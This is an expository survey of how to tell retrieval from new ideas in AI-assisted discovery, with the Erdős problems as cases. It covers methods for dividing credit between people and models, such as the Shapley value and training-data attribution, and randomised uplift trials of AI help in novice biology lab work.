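# Telling routine search from new ideas in AI-assisted discovery

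## What counts as search, what counts as new, and what uplift measures

AI models now take part in research in mathematics, biology and computer security, usually alongside people, and evaluators have begun to ask what a model contributed to a given discovery. The model may have looked up an answer published decades ago, run through standard methods faster than a person could, or supplied an idea nobody had written down. The result can look much the same in each case.

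Two problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show how much the cases can differ. Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and a public website records which are still open. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT problem 339 in October 2025, and it returned a reference to an existing solution. People on the website's forum had been discussing the problem; according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the search took one query and a screenshot.

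The other problem is how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat plane. Erdős conjectured that this number can never grow much faster than *n*. His proposed limit was *n*^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that contain at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and published their version as *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

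On a list of open problems, a problem changes from "open" to "solved" whether someone finds an existing proof or produces a new one. Thomas Bloom, who launched the website, has explained that "open" means only that he personally knows of no paper with a solution (Smithsonian Magazine, *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*). The label therefore doesn't distinguish problems whose proofs have been forgotten from problems that have never been proved.

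### Five kinds of contribution

Suppose a chemist wants to stop a dye from fading in sunlight and asks a model for help. (The example is invented.)

The model might find a Polish paper from 1974 that names a working additive. This is retrieval, because the answer was already published.

Or the model, with no access to journals and no trace of the Polish paper in its training text, works out the same additive from the chemistry of the dye. This is rediscovery, which means reaching a correct, existing result without being shown it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes what may be a real example. It used a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs repeated attempts. After the unit distance disproof appeared, researchers ran the harness on the same problem with internet access switched off. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's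 argument and produced a 22-page draft. The model could not look up the answer online during the run, but it may have already learned something relevant in training.

In a search with known methods, the model would instead have a robot test each of 4,000 catalogued additives under a lamp and report the one that keeps the most colour. Nobody would know beforehand which additive was best, but the method and the test of success would both be standard. Evaluators can group retrieval and this kind of search together as routine search, which may still be difficult or expensive.

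Recombination arranges known parts in a new way. The model's solution for protecting the dye combines two existing techniques: picture restorers trap light damage in a layer of clay, and drug makers wrap fragile molecules in rings of sugar. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, described an AI proof of another Erdős problem, number 1196, in similar terms. He said it revealed a previously undescribed connection between how whole numbers break into factors and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present one. His comment appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

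The last case is a new idea. The model proposes that the dye fades through a reaction that the accepted theory of such dyes excludes, which suggests a whole class of additives that no one would have thought to put in the catalogue. The benzene ring is the historical precedent. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) recounts that chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and August Kekulé had to give up that constraint before he could propose a ring.

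### Why the borders blur

The unit distance proof is hard to place on this list. Erdős arranged the points in a square grid, which can be described as part of the number system made by adding the square root of −1 to the whole numbers. Some fractions in that system have size exactly 1, and shifting a point by one of them moves it one unit, so many numbers of size 1 give many unit distances. The AI proof replaces the system with larger and larger ones, builds a grid in many dimensions from each, and flattens the grid onto the plane.

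Alon and colleagues trace most of the parts to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to produce one special number, whereas the new proof needs a great many. Infinite towers of number systems with the right properties were also in the literature, and Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from them. Alon and colleagues credit the proof with a new step, letting the size of the number system grow without limit in this problem, and with two new lemmas that turn this step into a count of unit distances. One could fairly call the proof a recombination of old parts, or one could argue that the new idea was seeing where those parts would disprove a conjecture that most experts probably believed.

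Many human discoveries also combine known ingredients, so if that disqualifies a machine's result as new, it disqualifies much of the history of science too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic study of research and development, follows Martin Weitzman in treating new ideas as mainly recombinations of existing knowledge. The view predates Weitzman, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) traces it through Einstein's "combinatory play" and Arthur Koestler's "bisociation", the joining of frames of thought that nobody had connected.

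A judge who breaks an idea into components will nearly always find those components in print. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested how well the model GPT-5.4 judged the novelty of research ideas with and without retrieved papers to consult. On one group of ideas, consulting the papers changed 22 correct verdicts to wrong ones. When the model wrongly withdrew the label "novel", it had matched each component to a different paper and called the whole "a fairly direct synthesis", even where human reviewers had praised the combination as new. Without the papers, it often recognised the same components as known but still credited the combination as new. The researchers read only five of these reversals closely, so they identified a way the model can go wrong but have little evidence of how common it is.

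Whether work counts as new also depends on which part of it you examine. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), 90.4% of AI-generated ideas contained methods that were not in the papers the systems started from, but only 10.5% contained a research question that was not in those papers. The line between search and new ideas is also unclear. Boden held that the great majority of historically original work by professional scientists explores an accepted style of thinking without changing its rules. She also held that no sharp border separates exploring a style from altering it, because even a small rule change makes something possible that was not possible before.

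Ross King, who built early robot scientists, asks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) whether the system made a non-trivial causal contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do. This test does not depend on how old the parts are, and it seems the right one for recombination, though experts in the field still have to decide what counts as "non-trivial".

### New to its maker, or new to history

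Most of this literature relies on the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between psychological and historical creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if it is P-creative and, as far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

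Boden says the girl loses some of the credit if an adult had been discussing the subject with her and had mentioned one or two of the key ideas. For language models, this kind of prior exposure is most of the problem. Evaluators call it contamination when an answer, or most of it, is in the material a model was trained on or could look up. A model trained on much of the written record has been exposed to something like the adult's hints on nearly every subject, and its developers may be unable to say what those hints were.

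Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia on the Erdős problems and found that some of its correct solutions were already in the literature. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, they explain that they read the logs of the system's reasoning to make sure it had not copied the published solutions, and they classed these cases as independent rediscovery. They also conceded that the system could have absorbed a solution in training or picked it up through some intermediate source, a danger they called "subconscious plagiarism". The logs can't show whether it had absorbed a solution beforehand, because they record only what it consulted while it worked.

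Some researchers respond by redefining P-creativity so that they can measure it. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) needs only a record of the model's earlier behaviour, and counts a response as original when it is far from a reference set of responses. *CreativeBench* (2026) similarly scores the distance between a solution and the model's default one. These measures of variety are useful, but they do not establish that an idea was new to the model in Boden's sense, because a model can depart from its usual responses by reciting something obscure.

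Albalak and colleagues add that the two senses are converging, because the gap between what is new to a frontier model and what is new to humanity shrinks as models absorb more text. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) had already noted that text outside a model's training set might be historically new too, given how much the training set contains. With a person, one usually establishes P-creativity first and then searches the archives to establish H-creativity. With a model, the reverse order is therefore often easier, because if a thorough search of the record finds no precedent, the model cannot have read one there. The search is never complete, and Feng and colleagues call their own classification at best an upper bound on novelty.

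### Four questions that get merged

Reports of AI discoveries tend to conflate whether the result was new, whether it was hard, whether it was important, and who supplied it.

It is easy to produce statements that are new but of no interest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly recipe: take *k* true statements, join every pair with "and", then do the same to the results. The number of statements grows roughly as *k*, *k*², *k*⁴, *k*⁸. Ten statements become about ten million billion after four rounds, and nearly all of them are uninteresting statements that appear in no book. In the paper, a theorem counts as new only if it is not easily provable from what is already known. That definition is sensible for designing a discovery machine, but it makes difficulty part of what "new" means.

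A result can also be difficult without being new. The *Stellar Colosseum* run worked on the same problem as OpenAI's model and reached the same central structure, but later. A problem can also stay open for decades without being hard. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled Erdős problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing, and Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the open Erdős problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. Importance is a separate judgement from newness and difficulty. Tao valued the proof of problem 1196 for a connection that he expected to matter well beyond the problem.

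Who supplied the result is a question of autonomy, meaning how much of the work a system did without human ideas, choices or corrections. Counting interventions does not answer it because, as King observes, replacing a bottle of reagent is not equivalent to providing the decisive insight. In the unit distance case, the model generated the mathematics in one go. People then worked with OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the exposition, and Will Sawin found a simpler route after reading the proof. The disproof did not depend on these real human contributions.

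Feng and colleagues designed their scheme to keep these questions apart, and giving autonomy its own scale is a clear gain, but they still combine novelty, difficulty and importance in a single scale of mathematical significance. The lowest level is called "negligible novelty", with contest problems and student exercises as examples, and the highest is a breakthrough of generational influence.

### What uplift measures

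Uplift is the gain in success, speed or quality that a person gets from an AI system, measured against a stated baseline without it. The baseline is what the person would have had instead: nothing, an internet search, other software, an expert colleague. For success rates the arithmetic is a subtraction,

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate with the baseline,

and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. Say 60% of students complete a laboratory task with a model, 45% with a search engine and 10% with nothing. The uplift is 50 percentage points over nothing and 15 over the search engine. Sawhney's case has a natural baseline of this kind, because he used to look for lost solutions with Google and, with enough searching, would eventually find a reference.

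Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents some that use it for any improvement in human performance, others that reserve it for help to people who intend harm, and one, OpenAI, that has used it for the difference between successive models. The word also presumes improvement, when access to AI may change nothing or make people perform worse. Some researchers use "baseline" to mean a control group, while others mean the same people's scores before they got the tool. The baseline also changes over time. Control groups in safety studies commonly get ordinary internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines now include AI, so a control group may receive some of the treatment. Measured uplift could then fall even if the model under test hasn't changed.

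Nothing in the definition of uplift mentions novelty, and the two vary independently.

| | Little or no uplift | Large uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **Not new** | A model restates a textbook proof that its user already knows | A model finds a lost paper that its user would have spent weeks looking for |
| **New** | A model proves a theorem that nobody had recorded and nobody can use | A model disproves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades |

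The measurement behind the bottom right cell is weaker than that behind the cell above it. A trial can time people searching for papers with and without a model, but a single breakthrough has no control group and can only be compared with earlier attempts. If most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, few of them may have looked for a counterexample, and the effort to find one would then have been smaller than the decades of failure suggest.

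Some developers' safety rules set one capability threshold (a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary) for help with known dangerous methods and another for help in devising new ones. Under such rules, a model that gives novices substantial uplift with published techniques can cross the first threshold without crossing the second.

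## Methods for dividing credit between people, tools and models

When a person, a search engine and a model have all worked on a discovery, one may want to know how much of the success is due to each, as well as the model's uplift. Game theorists, logicians and machine-learning researchers have proposed several methods for this. The methods measure different things, and some need information that researchers can't get from a finished project.

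### Removing one contributor at a time

The simplest method, the counterfactual test, is to determine whether the result would have occurred without a given contributor. Developers can run this test on software. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a way to train teams of AI agents in which the program scores a finished run, scores it again with one agent's part removed, and credits that agent with the difference.

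The test gives odd answers when contributors duplicate each other. If a mathematician and a model separately find the same missing lemma, removing either one leaves the proof intact, so each scores zero. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote would have changed the outcome, so on this test no voter caused the victory.

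The opposite problem arises when contributors depend on each other. Suppose the mathematician reduces her problem to an inequality that she can't prove, and the model proves the inequality but could never have found the reduction. Without either one there is no proof, so each scores 100%. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos reduced a problem about noisy communication channels to an inequality in three real numbers. OpenAI's GPT models then contributed substantially to the proof of that inequality, in long discussions with the three mathematicians.

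### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that avoids both problems by averaging. Imagine the contributors joining the project one at a time, and credit each with the increase in value at the moment of joining. Then repeat this for every possible order of joining and take the average. As a formula, contributor *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

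where *n* is the number of contributors, v(S) is the value that a group S would achieve by itself, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

Here is an invented example, in which the value is the chance of solving a problem. A person alone has a chance of 0.10. With a literature search the chance is 0.30, with a model it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.45. Without the person nothing happens, so every group that lacks the person has a value of 0. Three contributors can join in six orders:

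| Order of joining | Person adds | Search adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, search, model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Person, model, search | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Search, person, model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Search, model, person | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, person, search | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Model, search, person | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Sum divided by 6** | **0.30** | **0.05** | **0.10** |

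The formula gives the same answer for the model with less writing. The model raises the chance only when it joins the person alone, which has weight 1/6, or the person with the search, which has weight 1/3. Its share is therefore 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.10. The three shares add up to 0.45, the whole team's chance.

The model's uplift is larger than its share. The uplift is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for a person with no tools, and 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 for a person who already has the search. The share is only 0.10 because in half of the orders the model joins before the person, when it can't yet achieve anything. If credit were measured by removing one contributor at a time, the person would get 0.45, the model 0.15 and the search 0.05. These add up to 0.65, which is more than the team's 0.45 chance of success.

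*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) lists the four conditions that make this rule attractive. The shares add up to the total. Anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and two contributors who add the same amount to every group get equal shares. A contributor's credit for two results together is the sum of their credit for each. Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the total meets all four conditions.

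The Shapley value gives a unique division of credit once we fix v(S), the value each group S of contributors would produce on its own. On a real project, most of these values are unknown. Three contributors require seven values and ten require 1,023, but the project yields only one outcome, for the full team. Developers can rerun software with a component switched off, but a mathematician can't forget the solution and try again without the model. Evaluators would have to estimate her chances from other people's attempts at similar problems.

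Small changes in these guesses matter. Suppose the model in the example had a 0.30 chance of solving the problem without the person, with or without the search. The person's share then falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the model's rises from 0.10 to 0.25, although the team's chance is still 0.45 and the work done is the same. The list of contributors also matters. If a person and a model are both indispensable, each gets half the credit. If the evaluator lists the model's harness as a third indispensable contributor, each gets a third, so the machine side's share rises from half to two thirds.

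Shapley's conditions also create a problem with incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel extend his setting to cases where a creator can choose between several routes to the same result, and they prove that a rule meeting the four conditions must ignore the routes not taken. Their proof uses only the first condition and a weaker version of the last. The chemist with the fading dye, for example, could use the additive from the 1974 paper, which works very well but leaves her nothing to add, or she could invent a poor additive of her own. The rule rewards her for choosing the poor one, because she would get all the credit for it, whereas credit for the good one would go entirely to the 1974 paper. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the resulting loss to everyone else can be arbitrarily large. For the same reason, a person who cares about credit would rather rederive a known result than look it up.

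Dividing the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route removes this incentive. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this rule to an ordinary list of citations. But it breaks the fourth condition, and without that condition many different rules are possible. Their theorem allows v to include counterfactuals, as in the worked example, where most of the values are for groups that never worked on their own.

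### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern repair the counterfactual test in another way. They define a contributor's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes one must make before the outcome depends on that contributor. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, N is 0, and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. The mathematician and the model who found the same lemma get 1/2 each. The pair who supplied the reduction and the inequality get 1 each.

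These numbers show how close each contributor came to being decisive. They are not shares, since the six winning voters' numbers add up to 6. The measure seems to match how people think about responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports experiments in which the measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did.

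To calculate the degree of responsibility, an evaluator needs a causal model, meaning a list of the relevant events and the rules by which some of them determine others. This is feasible for a project with a few steps if someone recorded which step depended on which. But two reasonable people can draw the model differently. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only the two throws and the breakage, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, her degree becomes 1, because the evaluator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. An evaluator who objects that this imagines an accurate thrower missing for no reason can exclude that possibility, which returns her degree to 1/2.

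A person who finds a lemma an hour before the model's run would have produced it is in Suzy's position, so her score depends on the same choices. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for how normal each imagined situation is. This makes the choice explicit but still leaves it to the evaluator.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same distinction could apply to a researcher who starts ten identical runs of a model, one of which finds a proof. That run was responsible for the proof, but there was no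 reason beforehand to give it more credit than the others.

### Measuring the human share of a text

Where the product is a text, one can try to measure how much of it came from the person's instructions. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, do this with information theory, in which an unlikely message carries more information than a likely one. Let *y* be the finished text and *x* the human input. A language model assigns a probability to *y* without seeing *x*, and another after seeing it. The information in the text is I(y) = −log p(y), what remains unexplained by the input is I(y|x) = −log p(y|x), and the human contribution is

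φ = [ I(y) − I(y|x) ] / I(y).

If a text carries 1,000 bits of information by itself and 600 bits given the prompt, the human share is 40%.

The researchers collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, and had models either polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or a subject. The measured human share fell in that order, as it should. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure's ranking on 95.93% of them, but the researchers had excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which are the hard ones to rank. In real ChatGPT conversations, the measured human share was 92.86% for one editing request and 16.14% for one creative-writing request.

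This is the easiest method for dividing credit to apply to a real project. It needs the saved input, the finished text and the probabilities from a language model. If the model's developer keeps the probabilities private, a freely available model can be used instead. A second version does not need the input and estimates the minimum that a person must have supplied.

For discoveries, though, it measures the wrong thing. A hint can't account for more information than it contains, so a ten-word remark that makes a forty-page proof possible would get a tiny share of the credit. Someone who pastes in forty pages of another person's argument and asks for better grammar would get nearly all of it. Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality. The human input may also come partly from the machine. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on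 accountability, points out that an AI system's suggestions and clarifying questions can shape the goals and judgements a person later brings to the work. If a model proposes a strategy on Monday and the researcher types it into a new conversation on Tuesday, the formula counts the strategy as hers.

### Tracing an output to its training documents

A model's contribution depends on the work of the people who wrote its training text. Training-data attribution tries to identify which documents shaped a given output. In principle, one can apply the counterfactual test here too, by removing a document, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that this requires one full retraining per document, which is impractical for a large model.

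Researchers therefore estimate the effect with influence functions. The influence of a training document *z* on an output *z′* is

∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the model's error on a piece of text, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the model's weights change. H describes the curvature of the average training error. The product is large when weight changes that reduce the model's error on the document would also reduce its error on the output. The derivation assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, but developers seldom train large models that far. H is also so large that everyone approximates it.

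Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations on small language models. They removed all training sentences with a particular grammatical pattern, or about a particular fact, and trained a second model without them to confirm that the ability had come from those sentences. Then they checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. High-scoring documents were relevant on average, but they often lacked the pattern or fact in question. Earlier work they cite, on larger models, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases.

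Tracing a fact to the documents that taught it to a model is harder when many documents state it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but when it appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the made-up facts. Changing how the methods score individual words raised the proportion of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points on the paper's own test. Better scoring can't solve the whole problem, because when fifty documents state the same fact, even an exact calculation would show that deleting one of them changes almost nothing.

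Training-data attribution requires the model's weights and training text, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a person acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the desired claim. The most serious difficulty for the study of discovery is that a model may learn something by combining many examples. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that no particular set of documents fully accounts for what the model learned in such cases. Attribution could show that a model had read the answer in training, but failing to find such a document is weak evidence that the idea was new, because the methods often miss documents that are there.

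### Credit for success is not evidence of novelty

None of these methods measures whether a result is new. In the worked example, the calculation uses only the chances of success with and without the model. An index of old papers that produced the same chances would also get a share of 0.10. If the answer is in a lost paper that nobody could find without the index, and the index is useless without a reader, the person and the index each get half the credit. So a model that found an existing solution to an Erdős problem could get as large a share as one that proved a new theorem.

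An evaluator could try to build novelty into the value, for instance by letting v count only results that no one has recorded. The index would then receive no credit for finding the lost paper. But the evaluator must first decide which results are new, because the formula does not determine this.

### The argument against percentages

Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between people and AI. They argue that such a number "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified", because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can give different answers. Suppose a researcher spends three weeks on a reduction that fills one page, and a model then writes a nine-page proof of the rest in twenty minutes. The model did 90% of the work measured by length, but about 0.3% measured by working time.

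Tian and Narayanan also argue that contributions depend on each other. For example, a human reduction may make an AI lemma possible, and that lemma may in turn enable the rest of a human proof. A single figure for a whole paper can also hide differences between its parts. One of their cases is a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy message. According to the paper's disclosure, AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under high-level direction, while the two researchers chose the constructions and questions for an extension to several bits. An average would not accurately describe either part. Tian and Narayanan prefer that authors describe who did what, using separate scales for each stage of the research, and give prominence to a short lemma if it removed the main obstacle.

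A defender of percentages can argue that the Shapley value specifies the quantity it measures. Once the evaluator has fixed the contributors and the values, its four conditions allow only one answer. The method can also handle interdependence, because averaging over joining orders was designed for contributors who need each other. The defender could add that people will compare contributions anyway, and that a phrase such as "substantial assistance" implies a quantity without specifying what is measured.

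These replies work for software. A developer who wants to know which of five agents to improve can define success, rerun the system many times with different agents missing, and get a meaningful percentage. The replies are much weaker for a single piece of research, where nearly all the values would be guesses and, as the worked example showed, changing one guess can halve the person's share. In that case, a description of the components preserves more of what people know. It also separates a result's origin from its reliability, which a percentage tends to merge. Tian and Narayanan note that if a model supplied a lemma and a mathematician checked it, the check makes the proof more reliable but does not change where the lemma came from.

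### What it takes to make a discovery

Dividing credit between people and models assumes that a model can earn credit, which some philosophers deny in the case of discovery. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a view they call cognitivism, which holds that a discoverer needs certain mental capacities. They attribute one version to Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, who requires that a finding express the finder's competence in the field and that the finder have some insight into that competence. Other versions require broad knowledge of the subject. The view explains why the farmers who struck pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not make a scientific discovery, but the archaeologists who came after them did.

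Duede and Friedman respond with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring irregularity in the readings of a new radio telescope. She couldn't say what it was, and others had to explain its significance to her, yet almost everyone agrees that she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery requires either revealing a gap in knowledge, as she did, or bridging one that people already knew about.

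Duede and Friedman argue that an AI system can discover things without understanding them. Their main example is a system that searched for better rules for packing objects of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the objects arrive one at a time. A language model wrote candidate rules as computer code, a separate program scored them, and the best ones went back to the model for improvement, over about a million rounds. The resulting new rule packs bins tightly but avoids leaving small, useless gaps. Duede and Friedman hold that a calculator, which also produces results that nobody knew, only speeds up the search for solutions that people could in principle already obtain.

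The account relies heavily on that distinction. The bin-packing system also searched, by proposing rules and testing them against a fixed score. It is supposed to differ from the calculator because its human designers "could not have gotten there alone". This is the counterfactual test again, and the answer depends on how much time and computing power one allows the designers. The farmers' case raises another doubt. Their digging exposed something that historians then had to explain, but Duede and Friedman exclude it because an accident is not a success. A cognitivist could say that telling an accident from a success requires the competence that the account was meant to do without.

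Scientists who build such systems are often less hesitant to credit them with discoveries. King describes his robot scientist Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam studied yeast genes. It chose experiments to decide between rival hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A cognitivist might give Adam more credit than the bin-packing system, because Adam represented its hypotheses explicitly in logic. Duede and Friedman do not claim that AI systems are scientists or should win prizes. They also accept that current systems may lack the standing in a scientific community that some people think a discoverer needs, though they expect this barrier to disappear.

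### How people assign credit in practice

When people judge contributions without a formula, the credit they give depends partly on who made the contribution. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company. Each participant imagined writing a document with either an AI system (77 participants) or a human colleague (78), and chose how much authorship that partner deserved for various contributions. The researchers converted the answers to numbers from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

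The AI partner generally received less credit than the human colleague for the same work. When the two partners wrote equal amounts, the human colleague scored −0.16, close to equal authorship, and the AI system scored −0.67. When the partner wrote the whole text on request, the human colleague scored 2.70 and the AI system 2.05. Some participants explained that a person had to start the work, direct it and take responsibility for it, while others regarded AI as a tool, like a spelling checker.

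The gap was less clear for the contributions closest to discovery. For adding new ideas, the human colleague scored −0.79 and the AI system −1.03, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The scores also did not differ significantly for combining notes into a coherent text or for making recommendations. Since He and colleagues studied imagined office documents, their results can't establish how scientists would share the credit for a theorem or a drug. But the results do give a reason to hide the source of an idea from anyone judging its worth.

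## Randomised trials of AI help in biology and cyber security

Unlike a finished project, a randomised trial lets researchers estimate how people would have done without the model. They give many people the same task and randomly choose who may use the model. Several of these trials, known as uplift trials, concern biology and cyber security, because governments and AI developers want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network.

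### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose participants who resemble the people they are worried about. Students with no laboratory training can stand in for amateurs, and biologists with doctorates for a skilled group. The researchers then randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, which get the same task and time but different tools. They decide beforehand what will count as success and try to have the results scored by someone who doesn't know which arm produced them.

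Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did much better with agents, but less-skilled teams did not. However, teams that bring a working AI agent to a contest may already be better organised than their rivals, and the comparison can't separate that advantage from the agent's help. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, though large ones can remain when groups are small.

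A trial measures "uplift" relative to the tools its control group uses. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in 2026, defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. By that definition, a new model could show a large uplift while being no more useful than the model it replaced.

It is also hard to keep the control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that control participants may use commercial models at home in the evenings, which is much easier than getting hold of an unapproved drug in a medical trial. Participants in either arm may also give up on a difficult task if they have little reason to finish it.

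### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were beating biologists on written tests. According to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group with the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the safety classifiers that would normally block some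 biological questions, and blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus and the other materials were harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone assessed them.

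The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

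The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to roughly 12% of the model arm finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

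The secondary results suggest a small benefit. The model arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in that task widened to 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

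The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the model arm. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main outcome does. However, the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

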